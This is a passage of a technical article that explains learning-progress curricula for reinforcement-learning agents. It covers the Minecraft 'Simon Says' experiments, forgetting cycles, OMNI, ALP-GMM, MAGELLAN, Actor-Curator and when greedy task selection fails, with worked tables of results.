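The table shows the whole calculation for five tasks. The paper does not state how steep the sigmoid is, so the last two columns use a gentle sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−(z − 1.28))), and one four times as steep.

| Task | p_slow | p_fast | Score | z-score | Share, gentle sigmoid | Share, steep sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.192 | 1.99 | 53% | 99.6% |
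| Stone pickaxe | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.024 | −0.31 | 14% | 0.2% |
| Sapling | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.015 | −0.43 | 12% | 0.1% |
| Wood | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.63 | 10% | 0.05% |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.63 | 10% | 0.05% |

Three of these tasks changed by exactly 0.1. A proportional rule without reweighting would give each of them 31% of the practice, after setting aside 20% for uniform sampling. The Minecraft rule gives most of the practice to the iron pickaxe.

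The steep sigmoid looks close to greedy here only because there are five tasks and one of them stands out. With about a hundred tasks, several usually have z-scores well above 1.28, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, so they all get about the same amount of practice. Kanitscheider and colleagues chose this shape to stop the curriculum from training on just one or two tasks.

The main text of their paper says that the rule puts 90% of the sampling weight on roughly the top 20% of tasks, whereas the appendix says that it focuses on roughly the top 10%. Both may describe the same curve. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the sigmoid is the steep one from the table, the top 20% of tasks get about 89% of the sampling weight and the top 10% get about 65%. Real scores often don't follow a normal distribution, and the appendix notes that the curriculum sometimes focused on a larger or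 smaller share of tasks.

Reweighting has two drawbacks. It magnifies noise as well as progress at low success rates. If the success rates of two tasks have stopped changing and both tasks get the same number of rollouts, random variation produces a score more than five times as large for a task at 0.04 as for one at 0.5. Reweighting also makes the rule slow to respond when the agent starts to lose a skill it had mastered. In the table, the agent is forgetting how to collect saplings as fast as it is learning to make iron pickaxes, but the sapling score is only a thirteenth as large. Success at saplings would have to fall from 0.9 to about 0.3 before the sapling score matched the iron pickaxe score.

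### Obtaining items on command

Kanitscheider and colleagues call their test "Simon Says". The agent receives the name of one item in coded form and has five minutes, or 1,500 time steps, to obtain it. Success earns a reward of 1. The agent then gets a new target in the same world and keeps whatever it is carrying. An episode lasts up to 30 minutes, but ends early if the agent dies or fails two targets in a row. The next episode takes place in a new world, where the agent has a 50% chance of starting with its old inventory. In preliminary experiments, carrying over the inventory in this way made learning slightly faster, since the agent didn't always have to gather basic materials again.

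The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image of the world, along with its inventory, its health and a few other readings. Some of its controls are simpler than a human player's. For example, it can craft an item with a single action instead of using menus, and another action repeats the attack movement for as long as mining requires.

The 107 items include 24 that the agent can obtain on the surface, such as dirt and saplings. The rest need stone, coal, iron, redstone, gold, diamond or lapis (a blue mineral), most of which the agent can mine only with the right tools. The curriculum chose among 113 targets, because the list also contained six items that the researchers later realised were impossible to obtain.

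A target that the agent has never obtained has a progress score of zero, so the sampling rule rarely selects it. In this experiment, first successes came mostly from an exploration bonus, an extra reward for obtaining any item on the list, whatever the current target. The first copy of an item in an episode is worth 0.5, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and so on. A copy counts only if the agent now holds more of the item than at any earlier time in the episode, which prevents it from collecting the bonus repeatedly by dropping an item and picking it up again.

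The researchers multiplied these amounts by a coefficient before adding them to the main reward. A coefficient of 0.05 worked best with uniform sampling, so the first copy of an item added 0.025. At that rate, collecting one each of 40 easy items gives as much reward as obtaining the target. An agent with a difficult target may therefore get more reward by gathering items it already knows how to get. A smaller bonus would distract the agent less but also give it less reason to explore.

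The dynamic exploration bonus solves this problem by rewarding only items that the agent can't yet obtain reliably. A moving average tracks how often the agent succeeds when each item is the target, and an item earns a bonus only while its average is below 0.1. The agent can see which items currently earn a bonus. Because familiar items no longer distract the agent, the researchers could raise the coefficient to 0.5, which makes the bonus for the first copy of a new item 0.25.

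At first the agent learns to obtain a new item regardless of the target, because doing so always earns the bonus. As it obtains the item more often, it also succeeds more often when the item is the target. After the bonus ends, only the main reward remains, and the agent learns to obtain the item when asked.

### The results

Kanitscheider and colleagues trained five versions of the agent for about 50,000 optimisation steps each. Each run took 21 days on 32 GPUs, and they report one run of each version. They counted an item as discovered if the agent obtained it in more than 5% of the attempts in which it was the target.

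| Task sampling | Exploration bonus | Items discovered | What the agent could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | none | 17 | Some surface items, including wooden tools |
| Uniform | fixed | 43 | Nearly all surface items, stone tools and a few iron items |
| Uniform | dynamic | about 70 | All surface and stone items, most iron and redstone items |
| Improvement only | dynamic | 79 | Nearly as many as with absolute progress, but not steadily |
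| Absolute progress | dynamic | 82 | Also half the gold items and a few diamond items |

Without a bonus, the agent stopped discovering new items early in training and never went beyond the surface. With a fixed bonus, it discovered 26 more items. Making the bonus dynamic added about 27 more, and replacing uniform sampling with the progress curriculum added about 12. The bonus therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the total improvement over the plain agent.

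The last 12 items were probably harder to gain than the first 26. To obtain diamond items, an agent has to find a rare mineral deep underground and mine it with an iron pickaxe. But no version combined the progress curriculum with a fixed bonus or with no bonus, so we can't tell what the curriculum would have achieved alone.

Kanitscheider and colleagues think the curriculum would have had trouble without the bonus, which gives the agent a reason to explore when it meets an unfamiliar goal. They also describe two ways the curriculum builds on the bonus. When success at an item starts to rise, the curriculum selects that item as the target more often, so the agent gets many more chances to connect the request with the right behaviour. The agent also holds the item more often. If the item is an iron pickaxe, the agent will more often be in a position to mine its first diamond.

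The 5% threshold favors this curriculum, since the reweighting function directs practice to items with low success rates. An agent trained with a different method might exceed 5% on fewer items but succeed at them more often. The researchers expect that higher thresholds would give similar results after more training, but they didn't train the agents long enough to check.

### Why counting only improvement led to forgetting

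The version that counted only improvement treated every fall in success as zero progress. It reached 79 items, but the number it could obtain kept dropping sharply and then recovering.

Kanitscheider and colleagues' explanation starts with an agent that has learned to work underground. Suppose its success at collecting saplings happens to rise. The curriculum then selects saplings more often, so the agent spends more time on the surface. Being there also makes it better at collecting other surface items, and soon the curriculum selects surface items almost exclusively.

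Meanwhile the agent is losing its underground skills. The absolute version would detect this and return the agent to practising them, but a rule that counts only improvement gives those tasks a score of zero. By the time the agent stops improving on surface items, it has almost completely forgotten how to obtain underground items on request. Only 24 of the 107 items are on the surface, so the count of discovered items falls steeply.

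After about 1,000 to 2,000 optimisation steps, the curriculum again detects some improvement on underground items and returns to them. The agent recovers its skills quickly, which suggests that the network had kept much of what it needed. The cycle is about as long as the 1,250-step time scale of the moving averages, so the delay in the estimates may partly determine the cycle's length, although the researchers did not test this.

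This version of the curriculum scores relearning a forgotten skill the same as learning a new one, so an agent can keep getting high progress scores by forgetting and relearning the same items without learning anything new. With absolute progress, a drop in performance also raises an item's score, so the agent practices the item again before forgetting it completely. Kanitscheider and colleagues found that occasional practice of old items was enough to prevent these cycles. This takes far fewer rollouts than uniform sampling, which constantly practices every old item.

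The reweighting function gives little weight to small losses on mastered items, but a large loss still gets a high score. If success at an underground item falls from 0.5 to 0.2, its score is 0.21, slightly higher than the iron pickaxe's in the worked example. The agent may therefore become less reliable on old items before the curriculum reacts, but it does not forget them completely.

### Is progress a reliable signal on hard problems?

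Kanitscheider and colleagues conclude that learning progress is a "reliable measure of learnability". This could mean that a curriculum can measure progress accurately, or that an agent will learn most by practising the tasks with the most measured progress.

A rough calculation supports the first meaning for the tasks that the curriculum favours. Each optimisation step used about 17,180 of the agent's time steps, and an attempt at a target lasts at most 1,500, so each optimisation step included at least 11 attempts. If these were spread evenly over the 113 targets, each target would get about 125 attempts in 1,250 optimisation steps. If the moving averages used all of these attempts, the standard error of p_fast − p_slow would be about 0.013 at a success rate of 0.1. A steady rise of 0.05 per 1,250 steps produces a difference of 0.05 between the averages, nearly four times the standard error.

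But the curriculum doesn't spread attempts evenly. If 80% of the targets share a tenth of the practice, each gets only about 16 attempts in the same period. The standard error is then nearly 0.04, so a change of 0.05 is hard to distinguish from noise. The estimates are therefore weakest for the items the agent rarely practises, which are the ones it is most likely to forget. The absolute version still avoided cycles of forgetting, so its estimates must have been good enough to detect large losses.

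The second meaning has less support. The paper's plots show that the curriculum practised the items whose success rates were changing most. This confirms that the rule worked as intended, but it is not independent evidence that these were the best items to practise, because the rule calculates its sampling probabilities from the same changes. A direct test would give equal practice to items with high and low scores and compare how much the agent improved. Zhou and colleagues later came closer to this by training language models on problems with equal starting success rates but different measured improvement.

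The main evidence for the second meaning is that the agent discovered 82 items with the curriculum and about 70 without it. The researchers say results varied little between runs, but they plot only one run of each version and don't report the size of the variation. They also compared the curriculum only with uniform sampling, not with a success-rate band or p(1−p). An agent trained with a simpler rule that avoided impossible and mastered items might have discovered as many.

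The agent discovered 82 targets, obtained four more at rates below 5%, and never obtained another 27. These add up to 113, so the 27 must include the six impossible targets, which leaves 21 that were presumably possible. Measured progress was zero for all 27, so the curriculum had no basis for selecting the ones worth attempting.

Kanitscheider and colleagues published the paper as "partial work" because other priorities kept them from doing everything a peer-reviewed paper would require. A footnote lists what is missing, including ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) and comparisons with other methods. They also point out that the method needs a list of labelled tasks, and that measuring progress separately on each one takes a lot of computation when the list is very long.

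### Later tests of the rule

The closest follow-up is *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023). Jeff Clune is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent replication, but *OMNI* does report repeated runs, with ten agents per method. Zhang and colleagues used the progress curriculum without the dynamic exploration bonus. They tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft from which they removed hunger and enemies, and in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions. Both worlds are much simpler than Minecraft.

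The table gives the median number of tasks that an agent could complete at least 20% of the time.

| World | Number of tasks | Uniform sampling | Absolute progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 1,128, of which 1,023 are impossible | 4 | 55 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 | 1 | 4 |

Both differences are statistically significant. The Crafter result shows that the progress curriculum can make a very large difference without the bonus, at least in a world where the agent can reach the first few items by chance. But the test favours any selective method, because uniform sampling spends 91% of its attempts on the impossible tasks that Zhang and colleagues added. A rule that only learned to skip tasks with no successes would also have done far better than uniform sampling. BabyAI has no such added tasks, and average success over all its tasks rose by only 0.12 percentage points, from 0.47% to 0.59%.

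Zhang and colleagues also found and fixed a weakness in the reweighting function. An agent that acts at random may complete an easy task 30% of the time. When it first learns something and its success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the change counts for little, because f shrinks differences at that level. The task looks half-learned when the agent has barely started. They therefore rescale each success rate before applying f:

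rescaled rate = (success rate − random agent's rate) / (1 − random agent's rate)

With this correction, the same rise runs from 0 to 0.14, and the score goes up from 0.06 to 0.60. In Crafter, agents trained with it learned more tasks than agents trained without it. The correction requires testing a random agent on every task before training starts.

In *Syllabus*, Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) tested their own version of the curriculum in Crafter. Its success rates matched those of Zhang and colleagues' version throughout training. But the Syllabus implementation is based on Zhang and colleagues' code, according to its documentation, so the match is better evidence that the software works than that the original Minecraft result would replicate. Neither group repeated the Minecraft experiment with the 107 items.

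Engineers still use learning progress when nobody can rank the tasks by difficulty in advance. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to walking robots because it is unclear whether walking slowly on stairs is harder than running fast on gravel.

Sullivan and colleagues also compared learning progress with p(1−p) as the basis for a curriculum, which Kanitscheider and colleagues had not done. In Crafter, the p(1−p) curriculum did significantly better. In three other environments, learning progress brought no lasting advantage over uniform sampling. Sullivan and colleagues suspect that curricula of any kind work unusually well in Crafter and Minecraft, because mastering one item gives the agent the tools and knowledge it needs to obtain the next.

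## Task sets too large to test one by one

Measuring progress separately on each task takes too many episodes when there are thousands of tasks. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals. Testing each goal with 64 rollouts would take 1.6 million episodes, more than three times the whole training run, and would give only one snapshot of the agent's success rates. The estimates would still be rough. Near a success probability of 0.3, a change between two such snapshots must be greater than 0.16 to exceed two standard errors.

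Estimating learning progress from the training rollouts alone requires no extra episodes, but 500,000 episodes spread evenly over 25,000 goals gives only 20 attempts per goal. It also misses transfer between goals. If practising one goal makes the agent better at a thousand similar ones, their recorded success rates don't change until the agent attempts them. Methods for large task sets therefore treat an attempt at one task as evidence about others, which requires a way to judge which tasks are similar.

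### Tasks described by numbers

This is easiest when a few continuous numbers define each task, because tasks with similar numbers are usually similar. *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019) trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk along tracks with stumps in the way. Two numbers set the average height of the stumps and the spacing between them. Individual heights vary at random, so the robot never meets the same track twice.

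Their method, ALP-GMM, compares each episode with the most similar earlier one:

ALP(new task) = | reward on new task − reward on nearest earlier task |

If the robot gets a reward of 150 on a new track and got 90 on the closest earlier one, absolute learning progress is 60. The algorithm searches all the tracks tried since training began for the closest one, so it can detect slow changes, but that match may be anywhere from ten to ten thousand episodes old.

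A Gaussian mixture model, the GMM in the name, describes a cloud of points as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. ALP-GMM uses one to find areas of high progress:

1. The robot attempts 250 random tasks, and the algorithm records each task's numbers along with its absolute learning progress.
2. The algorithm fits mixtures of 2 to 10 clusters to the latest 250 records, treating progress as an extra coordinate. It keeps the mixture with the best balance between a close fit and a small number of clusters.
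3. For the next 250 tasks, it picks a random task 20% of the time. Otherwise it chooses a cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's average progress and draws a task from it.
4. It returns to step 2.

Portelas and colleagues compared this with random tasks, with the region-splitting method from early robotics, and with Covar-GMM, an older mixture method that favours clusters where reward has been rising. The table shows the percentage of test tracks the robot mastered after 20 million steps, averaged over 32 runs. Raising the maximum stump height adds more impossible tracks to the training set but doesn't change the test tracks.

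| Range of stump heights in training | ALP-GMM | Covar-GMM | Region splitting | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 39.6 | 33.3 | 32.1 | 18.2 |
| 0 to 4 | 38.6 | 27.6 | 23.2 | 17.4 |
| 0 to 5 | 34.3 | 24.1 | 20.5 | 12.6 |

On the original range, ALP-GMM also beat a hand-designed curriculum that moved steadily towards harder tracks. Under that curriculum, the robot ended up practising only the hardest tracks and forgot the easier ones. Shortening the robot's legs made most tracks impossible, and it then did better under the hand-designed curriculum, mastering over 20% of the test tracks compared with 14.9% under ALP-GMM. A larger four-legged robot mastered nearly all the test tracks even when its practice tracks were chosen at random.

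ALP-GMM also worked when each task had more parameters. When 12 parameters defined each track, two of which changed only the colour of the obstacles, the four-legged robot mastered 80% of the test tracks after training with ALP-GMM, compared with 68% under a hand-designed curriculum.

ALP-GMM counts noise as progress because it takes the absolute difference in reward between single episodes before averaging over a cluster. Covar-GMM avoids most of this problem but ignores falling rewards. It did slightly better than ALP-GMM in most tests on an artificial task space where the simulated learner never forgot anything. This suggests that ALP-GMM did better with the walking robots partly because it detects forgetting.

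### Grouping goals by hand

There is no obvious way to measure how similar two goals are when they are written in ordinary language. Gaven and colleagues designed a text-based environment, Little-Zoo, to study such goals. Each goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a list of the objects in the scene. The agent grows a plant by bringing water to a seed, a herbivore by bringing it a grown plant, and a carnivore by bringing it a grown herbivore. Growing a lion is possible in a scene with water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion. If a desk replaces the water, the goal reads almost the same but is impossible.

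| Category | Share of goals | Fewest actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 80% | – |
| Grasp an object | 16% | 2 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 4 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 7 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 10 |

The simplest way to estimate progress here is to treat each category as one task and combine all its attempts. This leaves five success rates to estimate instead of 25,000. It works well if the goals in a category become learnable at about the same time.

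Grouping works badly when a group mixes possible and impossible goals. Suppose the group for growing plants contained four impossible goals for every possible one. If the agent's success on the possible goals rose from 0 to 90%, the group's success rate would rise only to 18%. A curriculum that then favoured this group would still spend 80% of its practice there on impossible goals. Gaven and colleagues expected hand-made groups to fail completely in this situation, so they put all the impossible goals in a separate group. The curriculum with hand-made groups therefore started with information about which goals were impossible, which would be hard to get in a less artificial environment.

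### Predicting competence with a language model

MAGELLAN replaces the groups with a network that predicts the agent's success probability on any goal from its description. The agent itself is Flan-T5, a language model with 248 million parameters, which reads a description of the scene and chooses an action. The predictor uses the same language model with its own set of small trainable additions, so training the predictor doesn't alter the agent. It works as follows:

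1. After each episode, the system stores the goal and the outcome r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It keeps the latest 5,000 episodes.
2. The language model converts the goal and scene into a list of numbers, and a small network on top converts these into a predicted success probability, C(g).
3. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce the loss −[r log C(g) + (1 − r) log(1 − C(g))], which is small when C(g) is close to the outcome. Recent episodes get more weight.
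4. The system saves the predictor's weights after every update and keeps the latest 100 versions.
5. To estimate progress on a goal, it runs the predictor with the newest weights and again with the oldest saved weights:

estimated ALP(g) = | C_new(g) − C_old(g) |

6. It chooses goals with probability proportional to this estimate, apart from a random share that falls from 100% to 20% during training.

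If the predictor's newest weights give "grow lion" a success probability of 0.35 in some scene and its oldest weights give 0.10, estimated progress is 0.25. This estimate takes two runs of the predictor and no rollouts, so it can be made even if the agent has never attempted that goal.

The method depends on the predictor learning which goals tend to succeed or fail together. Before training, the language model's internal representations of possible and impossible goals were mixed together. By the end, they formed separate clusters, and the impossible goals were partly grouped by which object was missing. When Gaven and colleagues froze the language model so that only the small network on top could learn, the agent never got beyond growing plants.

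However, the predictor can change even when the agent hasn't. Before training, it gives every goal a success probability of about 0.5. As it learns that impossible goals always fail, its predictions for them fall towards 0, and the formula counts this as absolute progress of up to 0.5, even though the agent still fails at them. This false progress disappears once the early weights are no longer among the 100 saved versions, and the large share of goals chosen at random at the start probably limits its effect.

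### How accurate the predictions were

Gaven and colleagues first compared ways of estimating an agent's competence during 50,000 episodes of training, using sets of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 goals. To measure reference success rates, they ran 2,048 test episodes for each of the five groups of goals after every 1,000 training episodes. This took about 512,000 test episodes, roughly ten times the number of training episodes, even though they tested groups rather than individual goals. MAGELLAN's error was similar to that of the methods with hand-made groups, and it needed no test episodes. But the researchers averaged its predictions over each group before comparing them with the reference rates, so errors on individual goals could have cancelled out.

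They then measured errors on goals outside the training set. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual success rates over 500,000 training episodes, with eight random seeds. "Separate records" means that the curriculum tracks each goal using only the agent's attempts at that goal.

| Category | MAGELLAN | Separate records | Hand-made groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
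| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The method that keeps separate records has no data on a new goal, so it predicts a success rate of 0. It scored perfectly on carnivores only because the agent it trained never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN and the method that uses hand-made groups both overestimated how well the agent's skill with familiar carnivore goals would carry over to new ones.

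### What the agents learned

In the main experiment, Gaven and colleagues trained agents on 25,000 goals and counted a category as mastered when success exceeded 90%. Among the methods that did not use hand-made groups, only MAGELLAN produced agents that mastered all four possible categories. Agents that used separate records or uniform sampling mastered fewer, and they were significantly slower than MAGELLAN's agents at mastering those.

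Agents trained with hand-made groups learned even faster, although the two methods estimated competence about equally well. Gaven and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods explore. MAGELLAN picks some goals at random from all 25,000, of which only about 30 involve growing a carnivore. Once random picks have fallen to 20% of episodes, they produce a carnivore goal about once in 4,000 episodes. With hand-made groups, a random pick first selects one of five groups with equal probability, so random picks produce a carnivore goal once in 25 episodes. The agent therefore gets far more chances to grow a carnivore for the first time.

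This difference matters most when progress is zero everywhere. In a further experiment, the researchers interrupted a training run at ten points, replaced every goal with an unseen one and continued with each method. At one of these points, the agent had mastered grasping and growing plants but had not begun to improve at anything else. True progress was zero on every goal, so MAGELLAN had no advantage over separate records or uniform sampling. The curriculum with hand-made groups found the next learnable goals sooner because of its exploration. When the goals were replaced while the agent was improving at carnivores, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones and kept selecting them. It then did about as well as the hand-made groups and better than the other two methods.

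The full set of Little-Zoo goals has about 19.5 million combinations, 92% of them impossible. Gaven and colleagues used a smaller set, partly because random exploration would have taken too long to find learnable goals in the full one. Their results are good evidence that a language model can estimate progress across tens of thousands of goals in an environment with a few clear categories, but they don't show that the whole curriculum works with millions of goals.

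### Predicting improvement on mathematics and logic problems

Many methods that predict results on untested tasks predict success rather than learning progress. For example, *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) trains a network to predict how often an agent will reach a new goal after a few practice episodes, then selects goals of intermediate difficulty.

*Actor-Curator* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) predicts improvement directly, over sets of 12,000 to 30,000 problems. It trains a 3-billion-parameter language model to solve the problems and a second, 0.6-billion-parameter model, the curator, to choose them. At each step, the curator scores a random batch of candidates rather than the whole set, and problems with higher scores are more likely to be used for training.

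The curator learns from an estimate of how much each update improved the model on each problem. The system gets this estimate from the answers it has already generated, by calculating how much more or less likely the updated model is to produce them:

estimated improvement = average of (new probability of answer / old probability of answer) × advantage

The advantage here leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are right, so the advantage is 0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. If the update makes each right answer 20% more likely and each wrong one about 6.7% less likely, the formula gives 0.05, which matches the rise in success probability from 0.25 to 0.30.

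The estimate needs no new answers, but like Graves and colleagues' prediction gain, it measures improvement on the same examples that produced the update. So it would show an improvement even if a faulty checker marked the answers at random.

Gu and colleagues report the best score each method reached in its first 100 training steps:

| Test | Uniform sampling | Mean absolute advantage, by category | Predicted success near 50% | Predicted improvement |
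|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

The clearest gain is on ARC-1D. Uniform sampling was best on MATH500, and the AIME result amounts to two more correct answers out of 30. Taking the best of several test scores also favours methods whose scores fluctuate. In a separate comparison, Gu and colleagues kept the curator but trained it on the mean absolute advantage, which for right-or-wrong rewards measures only intermediate difficulty. This version did worse, so predicting improvement seems to have contributed to the gains. The curator added about 9% to training time.

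### Tasks that are learnable but pointless

Even a perfect measure of progress can lead an agent to waste training time. An agent that can collect one piece of wood can learn to collect two, then three, and so on. Its success rate rises on each of these tasks, so a progress-based curriculum will keep selecting them, and a large enough task set may never run out of such minor variations.

Zhang and colleagues designed OMNI to deal with this problem. It uses a language model to predict which tasks a person would find interesting to learn next, given a list of those the agent already does well. The curriculum then multiplies the sampling weight of every "boring" task by 0.001. Their Crafter experiment had 105 possible tasks, of which 15 were interesting and 90 were numerical variations such as "collect 7 wood". If all 105 showed equal progress, the variations would get 86% of the practice under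 a curriculum based on progress alone and 0.6% under OMNI.

| Result in Crafter (median of 10 runs) | Uniform sampling | Progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| All tasks learned | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Average success on interesting tasks | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

OMNI's agents learned more tasks even though they rarely practised the variations, presumably because skills from the interesting tasks transferred to them. In BabyAI, they learned eight tasks, compared with four when learning progress alone guided the choice of tasks. Replacing the language model's judgements with the researchers' own labels made almost no difference in either world. This shows that the model could identify the kinds of repetition the researchers had in mind, which is easier than judging what will prove useful in an unfamiliar field.

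Zhang and colleagues also tried an unlimited set of tasks in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the conditions for checking whether the agent had completed them, and a curriculum based on learning progress chose tasks from the growing list. The agent learned a median of 13 tasks, compared with two when the new tasks were random. But many of the random tasks were far too hard, because they could require up to ten steps in sequence, so the gain may have come as much from GPT-4 proposing easier tasks as from it proposing more interesting ones. Zhang and colleagues also expect that a system optimised to produce tasks the language model rates as interesting would eventually exploit flaws in the model's judgement.

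Later systems use language models to create whole environments. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposes a task and writes the code for the simulated world and the reward. The system then compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and discards it if it adds nothing new. It trains a separate specialist agent on each remaining task and records in the archive whether the agent succeeded. The language model uses these records to propose tasks that should be neither too easy nor too hard.

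*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses generated environments to train a single agent for the survival game Craftax. The agent's average return was 17% higher than with the best existing method tested, and it sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained with the other methods never won. The system chooses which environments to modify and replay using the learnability score, p(1−p), and does not measure learning progress.

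## When practising the fastest-improving task is the wrong choice

The task on which an agent is improving fastest may not be the best one to practise next, even when every task in the set is worth learning. A greedy curriculum always picks the fastest-improving task, so its choices depend only on the gain from the next stretch of practice. It can give too little practice to a task that starts slowly, or to one that is useful mainly because it makes other tasks learnable.

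### When the greedy choice is best

In *The Strategic Student Approach for Life-Long Exploration and Learning*, Lopes and Oudeyer (2012) imagined a student who has to divide limited time among several topics and wants the highest average score. They identified conditions under which the best plan is to move from easier topics to more complex ones.

The greedy choice, practising the fastest-improving task, is optimal if the tasks are independent and each has diminishing returns, meaning that each unit of practice adds no more than the one before it. Suppose an agent has five units of practice to divide between two tasks. The table shows how much each unit of practice on a task would add to the agent's success probability on that task.

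| Task | 1st unit | 2nd unit | 3rd unit | 4th unit | 5th unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect saplings | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

A greedy curriculum practises saplings for two units and then the pickaxe for three, for a total gain of 0.75. These are the five largest gains in the table, so no other plan can do better. The same argument works for any number of tasks. It depends on diminishing returns, which put each task's largest gains first, so the agent never has to get through a small gain to reach a large one.

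The greedy plan also moves from the quick task to the slow one, and with only two units it would skip the pickaxe. How much practice a task should get therefore depends on how much time is left.

A real curriculum can rely only on past gains, but if learning curves are smooth and the units are small, the last gain nearly equals the next. Lopes and Oudeyer also designed a bandit algorithm that measures progress as the student learns and approximates the best plan under more general conditions.

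Always practising the fastest-improving task works fairly well when tasks overlap, so that practising one leaves less to gain from another. If practice also never lowers the total score and its order doesn't matter, a standard optimisation theorem guarantees that this greedy approach achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. The guarantee doesn't hold when practising one task makes practice on another more valuable, which is the effect curricula are usually meant to exploit.

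### Tasks that start slowly

In reinforcement learning, returns often increase at first. In the earlier example of a task with a single decision, the rate of progress is proportional to [p(1−p)]², so learning speeds up until the success probability p reaches 0.5. The practice it takes to get from p₁ to p₂ is F(p₂) − F(p₁), where:

F(p) = 1/(1−p) − 1/p + 2 ln(p/(1−p))

One unit of training is the inverse of the learning rate. Suppose an agent has 20 units to divide between two independent tasks of this kind, with success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1. A greedy curriculum practises the easier task until its success probability reaches 0.9, because until then it improves faster. This takes 9.7 units, and the remaining 10.3 raise the harder task from 0.1 to 0.33, for a total gain of 0.43 across the two tasks. Spending all 20 units on the harder task would have raised it to about 0.80, a gain of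 0.70.

The loss can be much larger if a task has a long period with no progress. In the next example, the agent has six units of practice.

| Task | 1st unit | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.15 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A greedy curriculum spends its first five units on A, because each one yields a larger immediate gain than a unit of B would. Its total gain is 0.15, whichever task gets the sixth unit. Spending all six units on B would have given 0.9. Splitting them equally would have given 0.12, less than the greedy curriculum, because practice on B would have stopped just before B started to improve.

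If only three units were left, A would be the right choice, because it would gain 0.12 and B would gain nothing. With four units left, B is better, gaining 0.30 compared with 0.14 for A. A curriculum would have to predict gains at least four units ahead to choose correctly.

More accurate measurement would not solve this problem, because B looks exactly like an impossible task during its first three units. Random exploration can eventually get the agent through this stage, but it may take a long time. Pappalardo and colleagues' baseline curriculum draws a goal with no measured progress only about once every 20 decisions. If one draw counts as a unit, three units take about 60 decisions, and the agent has to retain what it learns from one draw to the next.

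### The full value of practising a task

As Pappalardo and colleagues showed, greedy choice is optimal if the progress scores rank the tasks correctly, the tasks are equally important, and practising one affects neither the other tasks nor later learning. They also derive what a curriculum should maximise when importance differs and practice has these wider effects. Let w(m) be the importance of task m, and let LPᵢ(k | m) be the change in success probability on task k when the agent practises m at decision i. E stands for the average over the randomness of training. The value of practising m is:

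w(m) × E[LPᵢ(m | m)] + Σ w(k) × E[LPᵢ(k | m)] + E[Σ Σ w(k) × LPᵢ₊ⱼ(k)]

The opening term is the expected improvement on the practised task itself, weighted by importance. An ordinary progress-based curriculum tries to estimate only this.

The middle term is the sum of the immediate effects on every other task k. It can be negative, for example if practising on the surface makes a Minecraft agent worse at working underground.

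If training consists of N decisions, the final term adds up the progress on all tasks over the N − i − 1 decisions after this one, assuming the curriculum makes the best possible choice each time. The choice of m affects this total because it changes the agent that will do the later learning.

For tasks A and B with six units left, the formula gives these values:

| Practise now | Gain on that task | Effect on the other task | Best later gain | Total value |
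|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

After one unit of A, the best plan is to spend the remaining five on B, which gains 0.6. Starting with B is worth 0.25 more, although its immediate gain is zero.

Greedy choice can be optimal even when practice affects later learning. It was optimal for the saplings and the stone pickaxe, which had diminishing returns, so each unit of practice reduced what the next could add. Greedy choice is harmful when practice increases later gains, as it does for B.

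Unequal importance is easy to handle if someone can state the weights, because a curriculum can multiply each task's score by its weight. Effects on other tasks are harder to handle, because almost any update to a neural network shared by all tasks can change its behaviour on every one of them. A researcher could measure these effects directly for 256 goals by training 256 copies of the agent, each on a different goal, and testing every copy on all the goals. With eight rollouts per test, a single decision would take 524,288 rollouts, and the results would still be too noisy to detect most changes.

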